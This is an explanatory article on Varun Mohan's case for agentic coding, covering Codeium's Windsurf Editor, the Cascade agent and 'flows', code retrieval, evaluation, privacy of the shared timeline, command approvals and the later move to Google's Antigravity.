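# Varun Mohan's case for agentic coding: the Windsurf Editor, Cascade and "flows"

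## What did Codeium launch in November 2024, and why did it build its own editor?

On 13 November 2024, Codeium, a start-up in Mountain View, California, released the Windsurf Editor, its own application for writing software with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). Varun Mohan, the company's co-founder and chief executive at the time, had spent the previous two years building AI add-ons for other companies' editors. Windsurf's main feature was Cascade, an AI agent in a side panel that can search a project, change several files and run commands. Codeium argued that AI should do more than complete lines of code, but should not carry out tasks in isolation from the developer. It used the term "flow" for an agent that works independently while keeping track of what the developer does.

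Codeium set out its official case in two unsigned posts, *Windsurf Launch* (2024) and, a little over a month later, *Innovation, not Productivity*. Cognition, the AI company that bought the product in 2025, now hosts both under its own name. Mohan's personal views come from interviews.

### Four terms and a renamed variable

Programmers mostly work in an integrated development environment, or IDE, the application in which they write, run and debug code. Autocomplete uses AI to suggest the next few characters or lines as the developer types. A copilot (the word comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant) does short, narrow tasks on request, and the developer checks each result. A coding agent works towards a goal over many steps, planning, using tools, editing files and running commands. These categories overlap. Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies,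 counts autocomplete as part of a copilot and expects copilots to become more like agents.

Suppose a small web application stores a heading under the name "title", and the developer wants to rename it "titleString". Autocomplete saves some typing at each place where the name occurs. A copilot, on request, rewrites one function with the new name for the developer to approve. An agent finds and updates every file in the project that uses the old name, and can then run the application to check whether it still loads.

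Mohan gave nearly this demonstration in spring 2025, in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Varun Mohan*. He changed the name in one place by hand and told Cascade to continue, and Cascade changed the rest. IDEs have long had a rename command, so the feat was modest, but it was interesting that Mohan never described the rename in words.

Besides Cascade, the November release included ordinary autocomplete and two other AI features. Supercomplete predicts the developer's next edit, even if it is away from the cursor. Command follows plain-language instructions to rewrite a passage of code or write a terminal command. Codeium removed the chat panel that other AI coding tools had, reasoning that a system able to take several steps can answer anything a single reply could, and more. The editor was free, but Codeium said the full version of Cascade would eventually require a paid plan because it cost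 the company noticeably more to run. Large corporate customers had to wait until Codeium was satisfied the product was stable at scale.

### From GPUs to autocomplete

Mohan and his co-founder, Douglas Chen, met in middle school and later studied together at MIT. Mohan then managed large-scale deep-learning infrastructure as a tech lead at Nuro, an autonomous-vehicle company, while Chen developed software tools for virtual-reality headsets at Meta. They founded Exafunction in June 2021, according to Contrary Research. Deep-learning applications need costly chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Exafunction's software let customers run these applications from computers without GPUs, and handled running them efficiently on GPUs elsewhere.

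Mohan told Lenny's Podcast that by the middle of 2022, eight people at Exafunction were managing upwards of 10,000 GPUs. The company had a couple of million dollars in revenue and positive cash flow, and had raised $28 million. But its business depended on customers using many different neural-network designs, each hard to run well. Mohan had dealt with perhaps tens of designs in autonomous vehicles and had expected other industries to need a similar variety. Instead, a single design, the transformer, was taking over. Even an early version of GPT-3 could beat custom-trained models at jobs such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. If everyone ran the same kind of model, everyone would need the same kind of infrastructure, and Exafunction would have little to set it apart.

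The team dropped the business over a weekend and two months later had an autocomplete extension ready for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's popular editor. Mohan told that story on a Y Combinator podcast, quoted in AIM Research's *For Varun Mohan, Insights Are Always Depreciating*. He called the first version "materially worse than GitHub Copilot", with price as its only advantage. Copilot cost $10 a month and Codeium's autocomplete was free, which the company could afford because its GPU expertise made each suggestion cheap to produce. Codeium soon trained its own models for tasks that Copilot did not yet handle, such as completing the middle of a line. Dell, JPMorgan Chase and other large companies then came to Codeium for secure installations that took account of their private code. Over 800,000 developers were using the extensions when Mohan and his colleague Anshul Ramachandran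 recorded Latent Space's podcast interview *Windsurf*, soon after the editor's launch.

### Why an extension no longer sufficed

An extension runs inside someone else's editor and depends on the programming interfaces (APIs) that the editor's maker provides. This was not much of a problem for autocomplete, since VS Code already had a way to show suggested text at the cursor. According to *Innovation, not Productivity*, three advances then came in quick succession: Codeium built a new search tool for very large codebases, it began to infer developers' intentions from their recent actions, and outside models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o became much better at reasoning about code. Together these made an agent like Cascade feasible, but Codeium now found that existing IDEs limited both what an extension could display and what it could learn about the developer's activity.

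The second complaint is hard to assess because neither company post gives an example of information that VS Code withheld. When a Latent Space host asked for specifics, Ramachandran skipped the API limits, saying they were already well documented. For the complaint about display, there is a concrete and rather odd story.

Supercomplete can propose changes to existing code, such as deleting a word on one line and altering two others. VS Code had no API that let an extension show such an edit properly, so Codeium's extension generated an image of the proposed code and placed it beside the cursor. Mohan told Latent Space that the feature itself had been ready for a while, but good engineers were spending their time working around the editor's limits, and VS Code's interfaces kept breaking.

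Mohan told Lenny's Podcast that the rate at which developers accepted suggestions tripled once Codeium could display them properly in its own editor, using the same machine-learning models. This is his best single piece of evidence for building an editor, because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the models had improved. But he gave the figure in conversation, without a starting rate or a description of who was compared. Elsewhere in the interview he used 30 per cent as an illustrative acceptance rate for autocomplete. Tripling that would give 90 per cent, so the image-based edits presumably started from a much lower rate. People who switch to a new AI editor in its first months are also probably keener on AI suggestions than people who don't, which would raise the rate by itself. The episode's official page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Building a magical AI code editor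 used by over 1 million developers*, describes a tripling of "adoption rates", but Mohan was talking about accepted suggestions, not new users.

Reviewing the AI's work raised a similar problem. Mohan expected AI to write well over 90 per cent of software, which would leave developers reading code for much of their day, and he doubted that anyone would use an agent that displayed its changes in an ugly, awkward way. Developers can accept a one-line suggestion by pressing Tab, but that does not work for a change that spans ten files. Codeium therefore added a bar at the bottom of the text panel that lets developers step through the proposed changes, within and across files, and accept or reject them.

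Codeium built its editor by forking VS Code, which means it copied the program's open source code and developed the copy separately. A fork starts with a familiar layout and works with many existing extensions, and its developers can also change parts of the editor that extensions can't change through the official API. Cursor, Windsurf's main competitor, had also forked VS Code, and the practice was common enough by late 2024 that Codeium acknowledged the jokes about it in the launch post. Forking also helps explain how the team shipped an editor within three months, although Mohan said the research behind Cascade took nine months to a year.

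The drawbacks of forking VS Code come later. The Eclipse Foundation's *Why Cursor, Windsurf and co fork VS Code* lists the continual work of carrying changes over to each new Microsoft version, licensing complications, restrictions on the extension marketplace and dependence on Microsoft's governance. The foundation promotes Theia, a rival platform for building editors, so it has a stake in the argument, but the drawbacks it lists are all plausible.

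A VS Code fork was also no use to programmers who preferred other editors. Many of Codeium's corporate customers wrote Java, and Mohan estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of Java developers use JetBrains IDEs such as IntelliJ. He thought JetBrains had by far the best Java debugger. He also found its IDEs much easier to extend than VS Code, which gave Codeium less reason to compete with them. So Codeium kept its extensions, promised in the launch post that they were "not going anywhere", and designed Cascade's underlying system to work in other editors too.

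Codeium only partly kept that promise. Contrary Research recorded that Cascade was available in JetBrains IDEs by April 2025, but Supercomplete, which Codeium had said it would bring to the extensions, was still exclusive to the Windsurf Editor. The JetBrains plugin is now in maintenance mode, and Cognition warns in its *Devin Desktop FAQ* that newer JetBrains releases can break it.

### "Innovation, not productivity"

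*Innovation, not Productivity* says that Codeium wanted to let people do work they could not have done before, a larger ambition than displaying edits better. Every AI coding tool promised to make developers faster, and the company regarded speed as the minimum for being in the market. It reported that developers were contributing to systems they had previously avoided because they did not know them, and that product managers, analysts and designers were writing code or queries themselves instead of filing a request and waiting for an engineer.

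Codeium said that almost every non-developer at the company had built an internal application, including a tool for preparing price quotes, a survey tool, a trivia game and a system for managing partners. On Lenny's Podcast, Mohan argued that companies had bought specialised business software, even though each customer wants perhaps a tenth of its features, because no technology firm wants to put its best engineers on an in-house sales tool. That changes if the people who need the tool can build it. Codeium's head of partnerships, who had never built software, made a partner portal instead of buying one, and Mohan said the company had saved more than half a million dollars in total on products it had been planning to buy.

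Conditions at Codeium were unusually favourable. Management had told all employees to build an application with Windsurf, the people who made the tool worked at the same company, and Codeium had found a secure way to deploy the results. Mohan also did not deduct staff time or upkeep from his figure of half a million. Codeium said that such applications need no engineer to maintain them, but it said this about a month after launch, before most of the applications had had time to break. The company conceded that the benefits might be hard to quantify and relied on anecdotes. These anecdotes make it believable that people without programming experience could get small, useful tools out of an agent in 2024, when this was less obvious than it is now.

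They do less to justify the decision to build an IDE. Mohan remarked that many Windsurf users probably did not know what an IDE was, and services such as Lovable and Bolt were already generating applications for people who never looked at code. His reason for building one was as much commercial as technical. He argued that a product that works only with the visible elements of a web page will struggle to do better than the general model it runs on, whereas one that works with the code itself, and learns from how millions of users change their code, has room to improve.

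### Break-up and renaming

Codeium renamed itself Windsurf, after its editor, in April 2025. In early May Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion, but the sale never closed. One reason, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, was that Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's intellectual property through its relationship with OpenAI. On 11 July OpenAI confirmed that its exclusivity period had expired (Garfinkle, 2025, *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*), and Mohan and Chen announced that they were joining Google DeepMind with part of the team. Google paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology and took no stake, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* (Cai, Hu and Lamba). On 14 July Cognition, which makes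 the coding agent Devin, announced an agreement to acquire Windsurf's product, trademark, intellectual property and remaining team, according to Windsurf's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025).

Cognition renamed the editor Devin Desktop on 2 June 2026. It also introduced Devin Local, a successor to Cascade, and gave users until 1 July to switch (*Windsurf is now Devin Desktop*, 2026). The program still includes the full IDE but now opens on a board for managing several agents at once. Mohan leads Antigravity, Google's agent-first development platform. Schneider (2026) presented him in that role on 30 November in *How agents are reshaping software engineering*.

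## What is a flow, and how does Cascade share context with the developer?

Codeium argued for flows by comparing timelines. In the launch post, a developer's work before language models is a single line of actions: opening a file, editing it, looking something up, editing again. A copilot adds short branches to this line, each ending when the copilot responds. The developer can catch mistakes quickly, but the tasks have to stay small.

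An agent's branch can be much longer, and it grows while the developer works on something else. Codeium saw two problems with this. The developer has to explain the task before the agent starts, and afterwards has to review the agent's work and merge it into a project that has changed in the meantime. Codeium also thought nobody had yet built an IDE around an agent because an agent that works alone hardly needs one.

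Codeium designed flows to avoid both problems by keeping the developer and the AI on one timeline. Say a developer lets the AI write some routine code, writes a critical part alone, and then returns to the AI. The developer would have to tell an ordinary agent what had changed. In a flow, the AI has already followed the edits and can build on them. According to the launch post, this only works if the AI can take in the developer's actions in real time.

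Part of the case rested on how bad agents were in 2024. In *Dream Bigger* (2024), Codeium complained that agents needed coaxing and took an hour to do what a decent engineer could do in five minutes. Mistakes matter less in a fast tool because the developer can correct it and try again. Codeium wanted its tool to work like Google, which quickly returns imperfect results that an expert can finish off, rather than like a "virtual librarian" who disappears for hours. This argument weakens as agents get faster and more reliable, and the company more or less accepted that. *SWE-1* (2025), which introduced the company's own software engineering models, described shared awareness as the right way to work during an "intermediate period" before models can do everything independently.

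Mohan's own argument has held up better. He told Latent Space that developers rarely start from a complete specification. They start with a general idea and find out which approaches work as they write. He said a written task is fine for a small new application, but in most real software development there is no finished description to hand over. A better agent makes it easier to try an idea and discard it, but doesn't remove that difficulty.

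### Knowledge, tools and human actions

According to the launch post, a flow needs knowledge of the codebase, access to tools, and real-time awareness of what the developer does. Copilots already had knowledge of the codebase, and agents added access to tools. Cascade's tools at launch included creating and editing files, listing directories, searching for text and running code.

Human actions were the new input. *Innovation, not Productivity* explains the idea with two programmers. If one watches the other open some files, run a couple of commands and make a few small edits, the first can probably tell what the second is trying to do. AI tools could have used the same evidence, but developers still had to explain everything to them. Codeium called the ordered record of a developer's actions a trajectory.

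Recording a developer's actions is easy, but deciding which of them to give the model is much harder. The model needs enough actions to include the one that reveals the developer's purpose, but not so many that this one is hard to find. Codeium said it used checkpoints and compressed the information, but kept the rest of its method secret.

Supercomplete, the feature that predicts a developer's next edit, shows more clearly how this worked. Mehul (2024), in *Supercomplete*, gave examples of edits that usually lead to others: a developer who adds a field to a data schema will want it in the queries too, and one who deletes a function will want to delete its tests. Supercomplete has to propose these changes before the developer moves on, and even a second is too long. The standard Git commands for listing recent changes were too slow, so Codeium wrote an algorithm that works out the trajectory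 in the background and represents it within 10 milliseconds. Because most of the existing code will stay the same, the system also saves time by generating only the changed parts, piece by piece.

Supercomplete came out for VS Code in October 2024, a month before the Windsurf Editor. An extension could therefore already observe enough to build a useful trajectory, which weakens Codeium's complaint that existing IDEs exposed too little information.

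### How Cascade finds the right code

Cascade uses several models. Mohan said on Lenny's Podcast that an outside model, usually Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, did as much of the high-level planning as possible, while Codeium's own models found the relevant code and applied the edits. He saw no good reason why Codeium would be the best at planning, but it had unusual data on half-written code and on how users change it.

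The division also saved money and time. Some customers had codebases of 100 million lines, or over 1.5 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). Mohan said that was roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times more than any model could process at once. The editing model was faster than Sonnet and could process more of the surrounding code, which he said made it better at applying changes.

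Most tools find relevant code with embeddings. An embedding model converts each piece of code in advance into a fixed-length list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. When a developer asks a question, the tool converts it the same way and looks for the closest matches. This search is fast and takes little compute, even in a large project.

The weakness of embeddings is that the model has to summarise each piece of code before anyone has asked about it. Mohan's example was a request to find every quadratic-time algorithm in a codebase. The running time of such an algorithm grows with the square of the input size, as when a program compares every item in a list with every other item. The function's embedding may well reflect that it deals with invoices or customer names, but Mohan doubted that it would capture how the running time grows.

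Larger codebases make this worse. *Dream Bigger* gives the example of a task that needs five snippets of code, with a model that has room for 20. A personal project of 10,000 lines has about 200 snippets, so the search succeeds if it ranks the five needed ones in the top 10 per cent. A codebase of a million lines has about 20,000 snippets, so the five have to rank in the top 0.1 per cent.

Codeium responded with Riptide, a search system that skips the summaries. A language model reads each snippet with the developer's request and scores the snippet's relevance. Thousands of these calls run in parallel on hundreds of GPUs, so the developer waits only seconds. This takes far more computing power than comparing lists of numbers. Hou (2024), then Codeium's head of product engineering, said in *Embeddings are Stunting Agents* that the company could afford this because its computation cost a hundredth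 of what competitors paid, but did not say how Codeium had made the comparison.

Hou also explained how Codeium measured search quality. A contact form that fits an existing website needs the site's own buttons and input fields, its styling rules and an example of another form, so finding just one of these is not enough. Codeium therefore used recall, the share of all the relevant items that appear among the top results. With 50 results, the formula is:

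Recall@50 = (relevant items among the first 50 results) ÷ (all relevant items)

If five files matter and the search finds three, recall is 0.6. To get realistic test cases, Codeium took commits, the saved sets of changes in a project's history. It used the developer's description of each commit as the query and the files changed in it as the correct answers. However, this method gives no credit for finding a file that the developer had to read but did not change, such as the existing button in Hou's example.

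Codeium's figures for Riptide's advantage over embeddings varied. The July 2024 *Changelist* said the company's new retrieval engine had twice the recall of the best embedding systems. In August the figure for Riptide was three times the recall, in November "3x better accuracy", and in December an improvement of 300 per cent, which taken literally means four times as good. Codeium published no data to support these figures and did not name the systems it had compared. Recall can't exceed 100 per cent, so a threefold gain implies that the embedding system found at most a third of the relevant code. That is possible on a hard set of large codebases, but it is a weak baseline, and beating it is little evidence of how well Riptide works on projects of ordinary size.

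Embeddings also remain in use. GitHub kept them in Copilot and reported that a new embedding model had improved retrieval quality by 37.6 per cent. *RAG is dead, right??* (Rogut, 2026) describes how Cursor uses an embedding index as one tool in an agent's repeated searches, although Rogut works for a company that sells such indexes. Windsurf was combining embeddings with keyword search by May 2025, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Windsurf with Varun Mohan* (2025). ZenML's *Pivoting from GPU Infrastructure to Building an AI-Powered Development Environment*, a summary of a Mohan interview, adds that the system analysed the structure of the code and ranked large parts of it on GPUs. Mohan argued there that finding five out of ten uses of an interface with embeddings is useless to a developer who wants to upgrade all of them. Reading code with a language model therefore seems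 to have fixed a weakness in embeddings without replacing them.

Better retrieval was also supposed to spare developers some typing. In many AI editors, they pointed the model to a file by typing an @ sign and the file's name. In Syntax's *Windsurf forked VS Code to compete with Cursor* (2025), Mohan compared this to using Google in 1999, when people wrote queries with "and" and "or" and named the site they wanted. He said most people at his company no longer mentioned files.

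### The rename, step by step

Mohan showed these parts working together in a demonstration on Lenny's Podcast. He started with an almost empty web project and a rough sketch, and asked Cascade for a version of Airbnb for dogs. Once the site was running, he renamed "title" in one place and told Cascade to continue.

Cascade replied that it had noticed the changed property and updated the rest, and the site still worked when Mohan reloaded it. Cascade must have got the old name, the new name and the purpose from the record of his edit. It then had to search the project for related code and make the changes, as any agent would.

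This demonstrated shared context well, but it was an easy test of inferring intent. Mohan had renamed a property in an interface, which declares the fields a piece of data must have. Code that still used the old name no longer matched the interface, so there was only one sensible way to continue.

Mohan suggested using the same method for larger refactors and migrations, where the developer changes one part and the AI does the rest. In those tasks, the developer's intent is often harder to infer from one edit. A developer who replaces a single call to an old logging function might want to replace every such call, only those in the same module, or just that one because it was causing a bug. The AI would have a better chance of guessing correctly if it had seen the developer investigate the bug, so a trajectory could be more useful here than the edit alone. Mohan did not demonstrate a case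 like this.

### Testing whether the AI can guess

Codeium did have a harder test, which Mohan described to Latent Space. The company collected open source commits that came with automated tests. It removed part of the code from each commit, leaving the work half finished, and withheld the developer's description of the change. The system then had to work out what the developer had been trying to do, find the relevant code, and complete the change so that the tests passed.

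He withheld the message because, in his view, developers never fully state the problem. Some of it stays in their heads, and some comes from conversations over coffee, on Slack or in a project tracker. A test that starts with a clear description leaves out what he considered the important part. Codeium also scored planning, retrieval and execution separately, so engineers could see progress in one of them even if the final change still failed.

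By May 2025 Mohan was describing a somewhat different version to The Pragmatic Engineer. The company now rewrote the commit's description as a high-level goal. It checked whether the model found the right files, understood what had to change in them and made the correct edit, and then ran the tests. It could do this on tens of thousands of repositories within minutes. It also counted unnecessary steps, because a person has to wait for them. This version is probably a better measure of an agent's general ability, but the model has less to infer because it is given the goal.

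Mohan contrasted his approach with SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that asks AI systems to fix real issues from open source projects. His colleague Anshul Ramachandran called most software benchmarks "kind of bogus" and said that no professional work looks like SWE-bench. Mohan said he would rather have benchmarks than rely on impressions alone, but he objected to how people optimised for them, for example by instructing a model to run a particular testing tool at set moments. He said the model gets worse when that instruction is removed. He thought that trying to gain the last 10 per cent on a benchmark probably defeated its purpose.

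That is a reasonable criticism, but Codeium's test also has gaps. The Latent Space host observed that it resembles SWE-bench, since both use the history of public projects. Models may have seen those projects in training. More importantly for flows, a half-finished commit records only the code, not which files the developer opened, what they searched for or which commands failed. Codeium said these signals made a flow different. Its evaluation of Supercomplete came closer to the idea of a flow. Mehul described taking logged trajectories from users and comparing each suggestion with the edits the developer went on to make.

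The company later added a test that starts in the middle of a Cascade session, with a task half finished, and scores how helpfully, efficiently and correctly the model handles the next request. It used this test on SWE-1, which a small team had trained with data from the shared timeline. SWE-1 came close to the leading models, but Ramachandran conceded in VentureBeat's *Software engineering native AI models have arrived* that even the company's own benchmark did not show it to be better than all the others.

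### "As explicit as possible"

Asked by Lenny's host what advice he would give every new user, Mohan told them to be patient and as explicit as possible, because Cascade could otherwise make many irrelevant changes. He also advised starting small, because an agent asked to refactor a whole directory may misunderstand and wreck 20 files. With practice, he said, users learn what the product can and can't do, although its abilities change every three months or so.

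This is sensible advice, but it fits awkwardly with Codeium's description of the product as a "mind-meld". A few months earlier, Mohan had told Latent Space that asking people to give explicit instructions would probably become a bad pattern, and that he wanted the AI to suggest the rest of a change unprompted. That was a goal, while the later advice was for users of the existing product, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but they do show how much of the goal remained.

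Flows save developers the most explaining in the middle of a task, when their edits are already evidence of what they want and "continue" may be enough. When they start a new task, Cascade has little or no trajectory to learn from, so they have to explain what they want, as they would to any other agent.

The editor also doesn't record much of what shapes a task. If a developer's intentions come partly from conversations over coffee, as Mohan said, a record of files and commands won't contain them. Hou (2025), in *Windsurf everywhere, doing everything, all at once*, gave the example of a new dashboard page, which begins with customer requests on Slack, planning documents and a designer's drawings before anyone writes code. Windsurf responded by connecting the agent to more of these sources. That gives the agent more background, but a written request on Slack is still an explicit instruction,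 even though it is addressed to someone else.

The claim that human and AI always work on exactly the same state was too strong, even inside the editor. Codeium had to compress the developer's actions to make them usable, so the AI worked from a selection of them. Developers can also run several Cascades at once, and Windsurf's documentation warns that if two of them edit the same file at the same time, the second edit may fail.

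### What was new about it?

Rival tools also learned from recent actions. Pike's *The Era of Tab Continuation* describes how Cursor's Tab feature predicted a developer's next change from recent edits, copied text and other signals. Supermaven, a competing autocomplete tool, advertised a model trained on sequences of edits as well as finished files. Supercomplete was a similar feature, and Codeium can't claim the basic idea of inferring intent from edits as its own.

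Giving this information to an agent was more distinctive. A next-edit feature makes one suggestion and waits for the developer to press Tab, whereas Cascade could act on the same kind of evidence over many steps. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), Hou presented this as the main difference from Cursor, saying that an agent has to both observe the developer's work and be able to act on it. The company's *Changelist* for November 2024 described Cascade more modestly, as a chat feature that can draw on the whole repository and edit multiple files. That description would also have fit a good rival product. Flows look like a useful combination of existing techniques, with a better explanation of why they belong together than most competitors offered.

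### What the timeline records

To follow a developer's work, Cascade first tracked edits in the text editor and soon added terminal output. By spring 2025, according to *SWE-1*, the shared timeline also covered terminal commands, copied text, searches within the editor and some of what the developer did in a browser preview. Programmers routinely copy passwords and access keys, and error messages can contain customer data, so a tool that reads all this to guess the next edit may pick up things the developer never meant to share.

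Windsurf let users list files and folders that Cascade must not view or edit, and large customers could enforce such a list across all their projects. This helps protect a file of passwords, but it may not protect a password that someone has copied out of that file, because the rule applies to file locations rather than to the text itself.

Mohan said large customers could keep their indexed code on their own systems. But an outside model did most of Cascade's planning, so the code that Codeium's search selected as most relevant had to reach whoever ran that model.

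Mohan told Lenny's Podcast that the company also used the data to train models on users' preferences, and that it received tens of millions of pieces of feedback every hour. For example, whether someone accepted a change helped show whether Cascade had retrieved the right code. *SWE-1* explains that the shared timeline showed which steps the company's models could complete without help and where users had to step in. The company regarded this as its main advantage over larger AI laboratories, so it had a commercial reason to observe more than any single suggestion required.

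Employers might also be interested in the record. Codeium hoped that Windsurf would eventually learn an organisation's best practices from common trajectories. New employees could learn from how experienced colleagues solve a problem. A company could also use much the same data to judge how its programmers spend their day. Codeium's posts about flows discuss the benefits of the shared timeline at length but don't mention this possibility.

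## How much should a coding agent do alone, and where does the human stay?

Codeium could also see from the shared timeline how often developers had to correct the agent, and Mohan wanted that number to keep falling. Soon after Windsurf's launch, a Latent Space host asked whether Cascade might become more like Devin, which takes a task and works on it from start to finish. Mohan replied that the product should become fully agentic and that limited human interaction was "100% the goal".

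Earlier in the same interview, he rejected products in which the developer writes a task and waits for the result. In January 2025 he told Syntax that a company trying to replace engineers would build a "blob" that ran asynchronously and let people look at its answer afterwards. He said Codeium cared about how the human and the AI work together.

These statements are consistent if collaboration was a temporary method and autonomy was the eventual goal. Cascade was supposed to need fewer written instructions as it got better at inferring what developers wanted.

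"Limited human interaction" can mean that developers approve and correct less, or that they decide less about what to build. Better models reduce the need for approvals and corrections. But if Mohan is right that developers work out what they want as they write, many decisions will still come up partway through the work, and developers can't give those to an agent in advance.

At this stage Mohan also wanted agents to be quick. He sometimes found Cascade too slow, and he told Syntax he was not that excited about a model that thinks for ten minutes if it could run a few commands and answer in ten seconds. He wanted the agent to do more by itself during a short wait, rather than work alone for an afternoon.

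### When is a task ready for automation?

Corporate customers kept asking Codeium when its agent would complete tasks from end to end. Ramachandran told Latent Space that it depended on how often people had to step in. A kind of task can become fully automatic if people never have to correct the agent's work and the agent doesn't need clues about their intentions. But if a human always has to fix the work, full automation would make the agent something like a linter, a tool that flags possible problems in code, with output that nobody reads. He expected Codeium to identify tasks it could automate quickly because it had so much data.

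Mohan said the company could see when someone accepted a change and then deleted three or four items from it. Even so, Ramachandran's rule only works if someone competent reads the code, because a low correction rate can also mean that developers haven't noticed the mistakes. A security flaw, for example, can go unnoticed in working code for months.

Mohan's rough estimates suggest that he saw Windsurf as an early step. He told The Pragmatic Engineer in May 2025 that he wanted to cut the time it takes to build an application by 99 per cent. He put the reduction at probably 20 per cent before Windsurf and over 40 per cent after it. A project that once took 100 hours would therefore still take almost 60, compared with his target of one.

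### Commands, rollback and parallel agents

An agent that can run commands can check its own work. Hou gave Syntax the example of a unit test, a short program that checks one part of a larger one. A chat assistant has one chance to write the test correctly, while an agent can run it, see what fails, adjust the test or the code, and try again.

At launch, however, Cascade had to ask permission for every command, so it might have to wait for a click on each attempt. Mohan called this one of the most annoying parts of the product, but he accepted it because a command can do serious damage. He gave the example of "rm -rf" running on his hard disk, which would delete files and folders without asking for confirmation. He joked that an agent like this really would become a virus, which is what a Hacker News commenter had called Codeium's first product.

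The simplest remedy is to run the agent on another machine, where a mistake does little damage. Mohan was open to that but thought it solved only part of the problem. He thought the system needed to save snapshots as the agent worked, on a remote machine as well as a local one, so that it could return to an earlier state and try something else. The agent also had to go back to the human at the right moments, which is harder to engineer than snapshots because the agent has to detect its own uncertainty.

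Snapshots would also make it easier to run several attempts at once. Codeium had looked into running multiple trajectories to test different hypotheses, then choosing the most interesting one. It had not released this, partly because the attempts would take longer and partly because of side effects, the changes a command makes to its surroundings. If one attempt upgrades a library while another is testing code that relies on the old version, the test may fail for a reason unrelated to the code. Mohan thought these problems were solvable without a separate computer for each attempt, since most attempts would write only thousands or tens of thousands of bytes.

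A snapshot restores the agent's own machine, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment in another company's system. In 20VC's *Windsurf Founder on Will Model Companies Own the App Layer* (2025), a speaker who is almost certainly Mohan doubted that agents were good enough to write to a database in an arbitrary workflow without human supervision.

Mohan had a related worry about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside services. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that it could give everyone immediate access to everything, including the power to make changes. The host suggested restricting an agent to, say, one test table in a database. Mohan agreed that users should be able to set such limits, but said that people with 50 services would find setting them tedious and often wouldn't bother. He thought access controls that account for the user, the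 service and the codebase might solve this. He also worried that MCP was too rigid, because models could already write their own connections to other software. He said the industry was still working out how much freedom to give models.

Codeium soon relaxed the rule on approvals. Wave 1, its first batch of new features after the launch, included automated terminal commands. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Hou described using a language model to decide whether each command could run automatically. A routine Git command might run without approval, while "rm -rf" would probably need confirmation.

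This reduces the annoyance more than the danger. AI Engineer cautions that Hou's examples describe intended behaviour and don't guarantee it for every command. Even Git, which programmers use to keep old versions of their work, has commands that discard changes not yet saved to its history. When the model misjudges a command, the user still needs the rollback Mohan asked for.

### What, how and doing

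On Lenny's Podcast, Mohan divided engineering into deciding what to solve, deciding how to solve it, and solving it. If an online shop is losing customers at the checkout, for example, someone has to decide whether this matters more than the shop's other problems, choose between a shorter form and a new payment provider, and then write the code. Mohan expected AI to do the vast majority, if not all, of the last part. He thought it would increasingly choose the method too, once it understood a company's code and best practices. Engineers would concentrate on which business problems to solve and what the product should be able to do.

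The division is less clear than it sounds, because in the same answer Mohan said engineers would still be "making the right technical decisions", which is a fair description of deciding how to solve a problem. He also thought they would benefit from knowing how the lower layers of a system work. Few web developers ever touch operating system internals, but those who have studied them are better at finding out why an application is slow.

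When The Pragmatic Engineer brought up the future of the profession, Mohan mentioned a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would generate 90 per cent of all committed code. Mohan expected this to come true but asked "so what?" He said developers do more than write code and would still be in the loop.

Windsurf had a bar at the bottom of its text panel for reviewing the AI's work. Hou compared it to a tool for resolving merge conflicts, which programmers use when two people have changed the same lines. Wes Bos, one of Syntax's hosts, said he used to feel overwhelmed and give up when he asked an AI to do too much, but had let it do a lot more as the interfaces improved.

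Bos's experience supports Mohan's view that the display affects how much people will delegate, but it doesn't show how much they can safely delegate. Although the bar makes a bad change easy to reject, the developer still has to recognise it as bad, and that gets harder as the agent writes more of the code and the developer knows less of it.

People who can't read code are in a worse position when "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI, with little or no attention to the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's host observed that less technical people often get about 70 per cent of the way and then get stuck. Mohan recognised the problem. Agents sometimes make a series of changes that don't make sense. A developer who has seen an agent fail five times will look at the code, find the step that went wrong and return to one that worked. Someone who doesn't understand the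 code can only ask again, in what Mohan called "a state of helplessness".

Mohan wanted to help these users without designing the whole product for them. He also drew a broader lesson from the problem, that the agent was still far from autonomous if real developers constantly had to fix its mistakes. He still expected people who can't code to produce plenty of software. For some projects, they would need only plain English and the finished application, but others would have database or performance problems and need someone who could investigate the underlying layers. This is more cautious than Codeium's earlier statement that its employees' home-made applications needed no engineer to maintain them.

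### From Cascade to the Agent Manager

Background agents were a prominent topic by June 2025. 20VC's *Windsurf CEO & Co-Founder, Varun Mohan* (2025) lists the segment "Async Agents Are Coming But Most Will Fail & Why?". The show probably wrote that title, so it is weak evidence of Mohan's exact view, but it fits what he had told Syntax about the blob. Less than six months later, he was presenting a product built around asynchronous agents.

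Google released Antigravity in November 2025 with an editor, a browser and an Agent Manager, where developers can start several agents in different workspaces and watch them work. Google wrote in its launch post that an agent can write a new feature, launch the application from the terminal and test the feature in the browser, all "without synchronous human intervention".

In a podcast episode that Google (2025) released on 25 November, Mohan discussed agents and the IDE and demonstrated the platform. He again used an Airbnb for dogs as his example, but this time the episode also covered artifacts (plans, screenshots and other items that agents produce so that people can follow their work), asynchronous user feedback, browser testing and parallel conversations with agents.

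Antigravity partly met the conditions Mohan set in 2024. Separate workspaces make agents less likely to overwrite each other's files, although they don't help if two agents change the same outside database. Browser tests let an agent catch some of its mistakes before a person has to. The app now also has permissions and a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach (Copes, 2026, *The complete guide to Google Antigravity*).

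The human's place changed more. AI Engineer's *Defying Gravity* (2025) addresses where a developer should supervise an agent that can do more than edit code. It is based on a talk by Hou, who had become Antigravity's head of product engineering. Cascade's users supervised it in the editor while they worked on the same files. The Agent Manager moves supervision to a separate screen, and more of it happens before and after the agent works. Copes takes new users through roughly that sequence. They plan the first task with a /plan command, watch the agent work, let a browser agent test the page, and review the changes.

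### "A massively depreciating asset"

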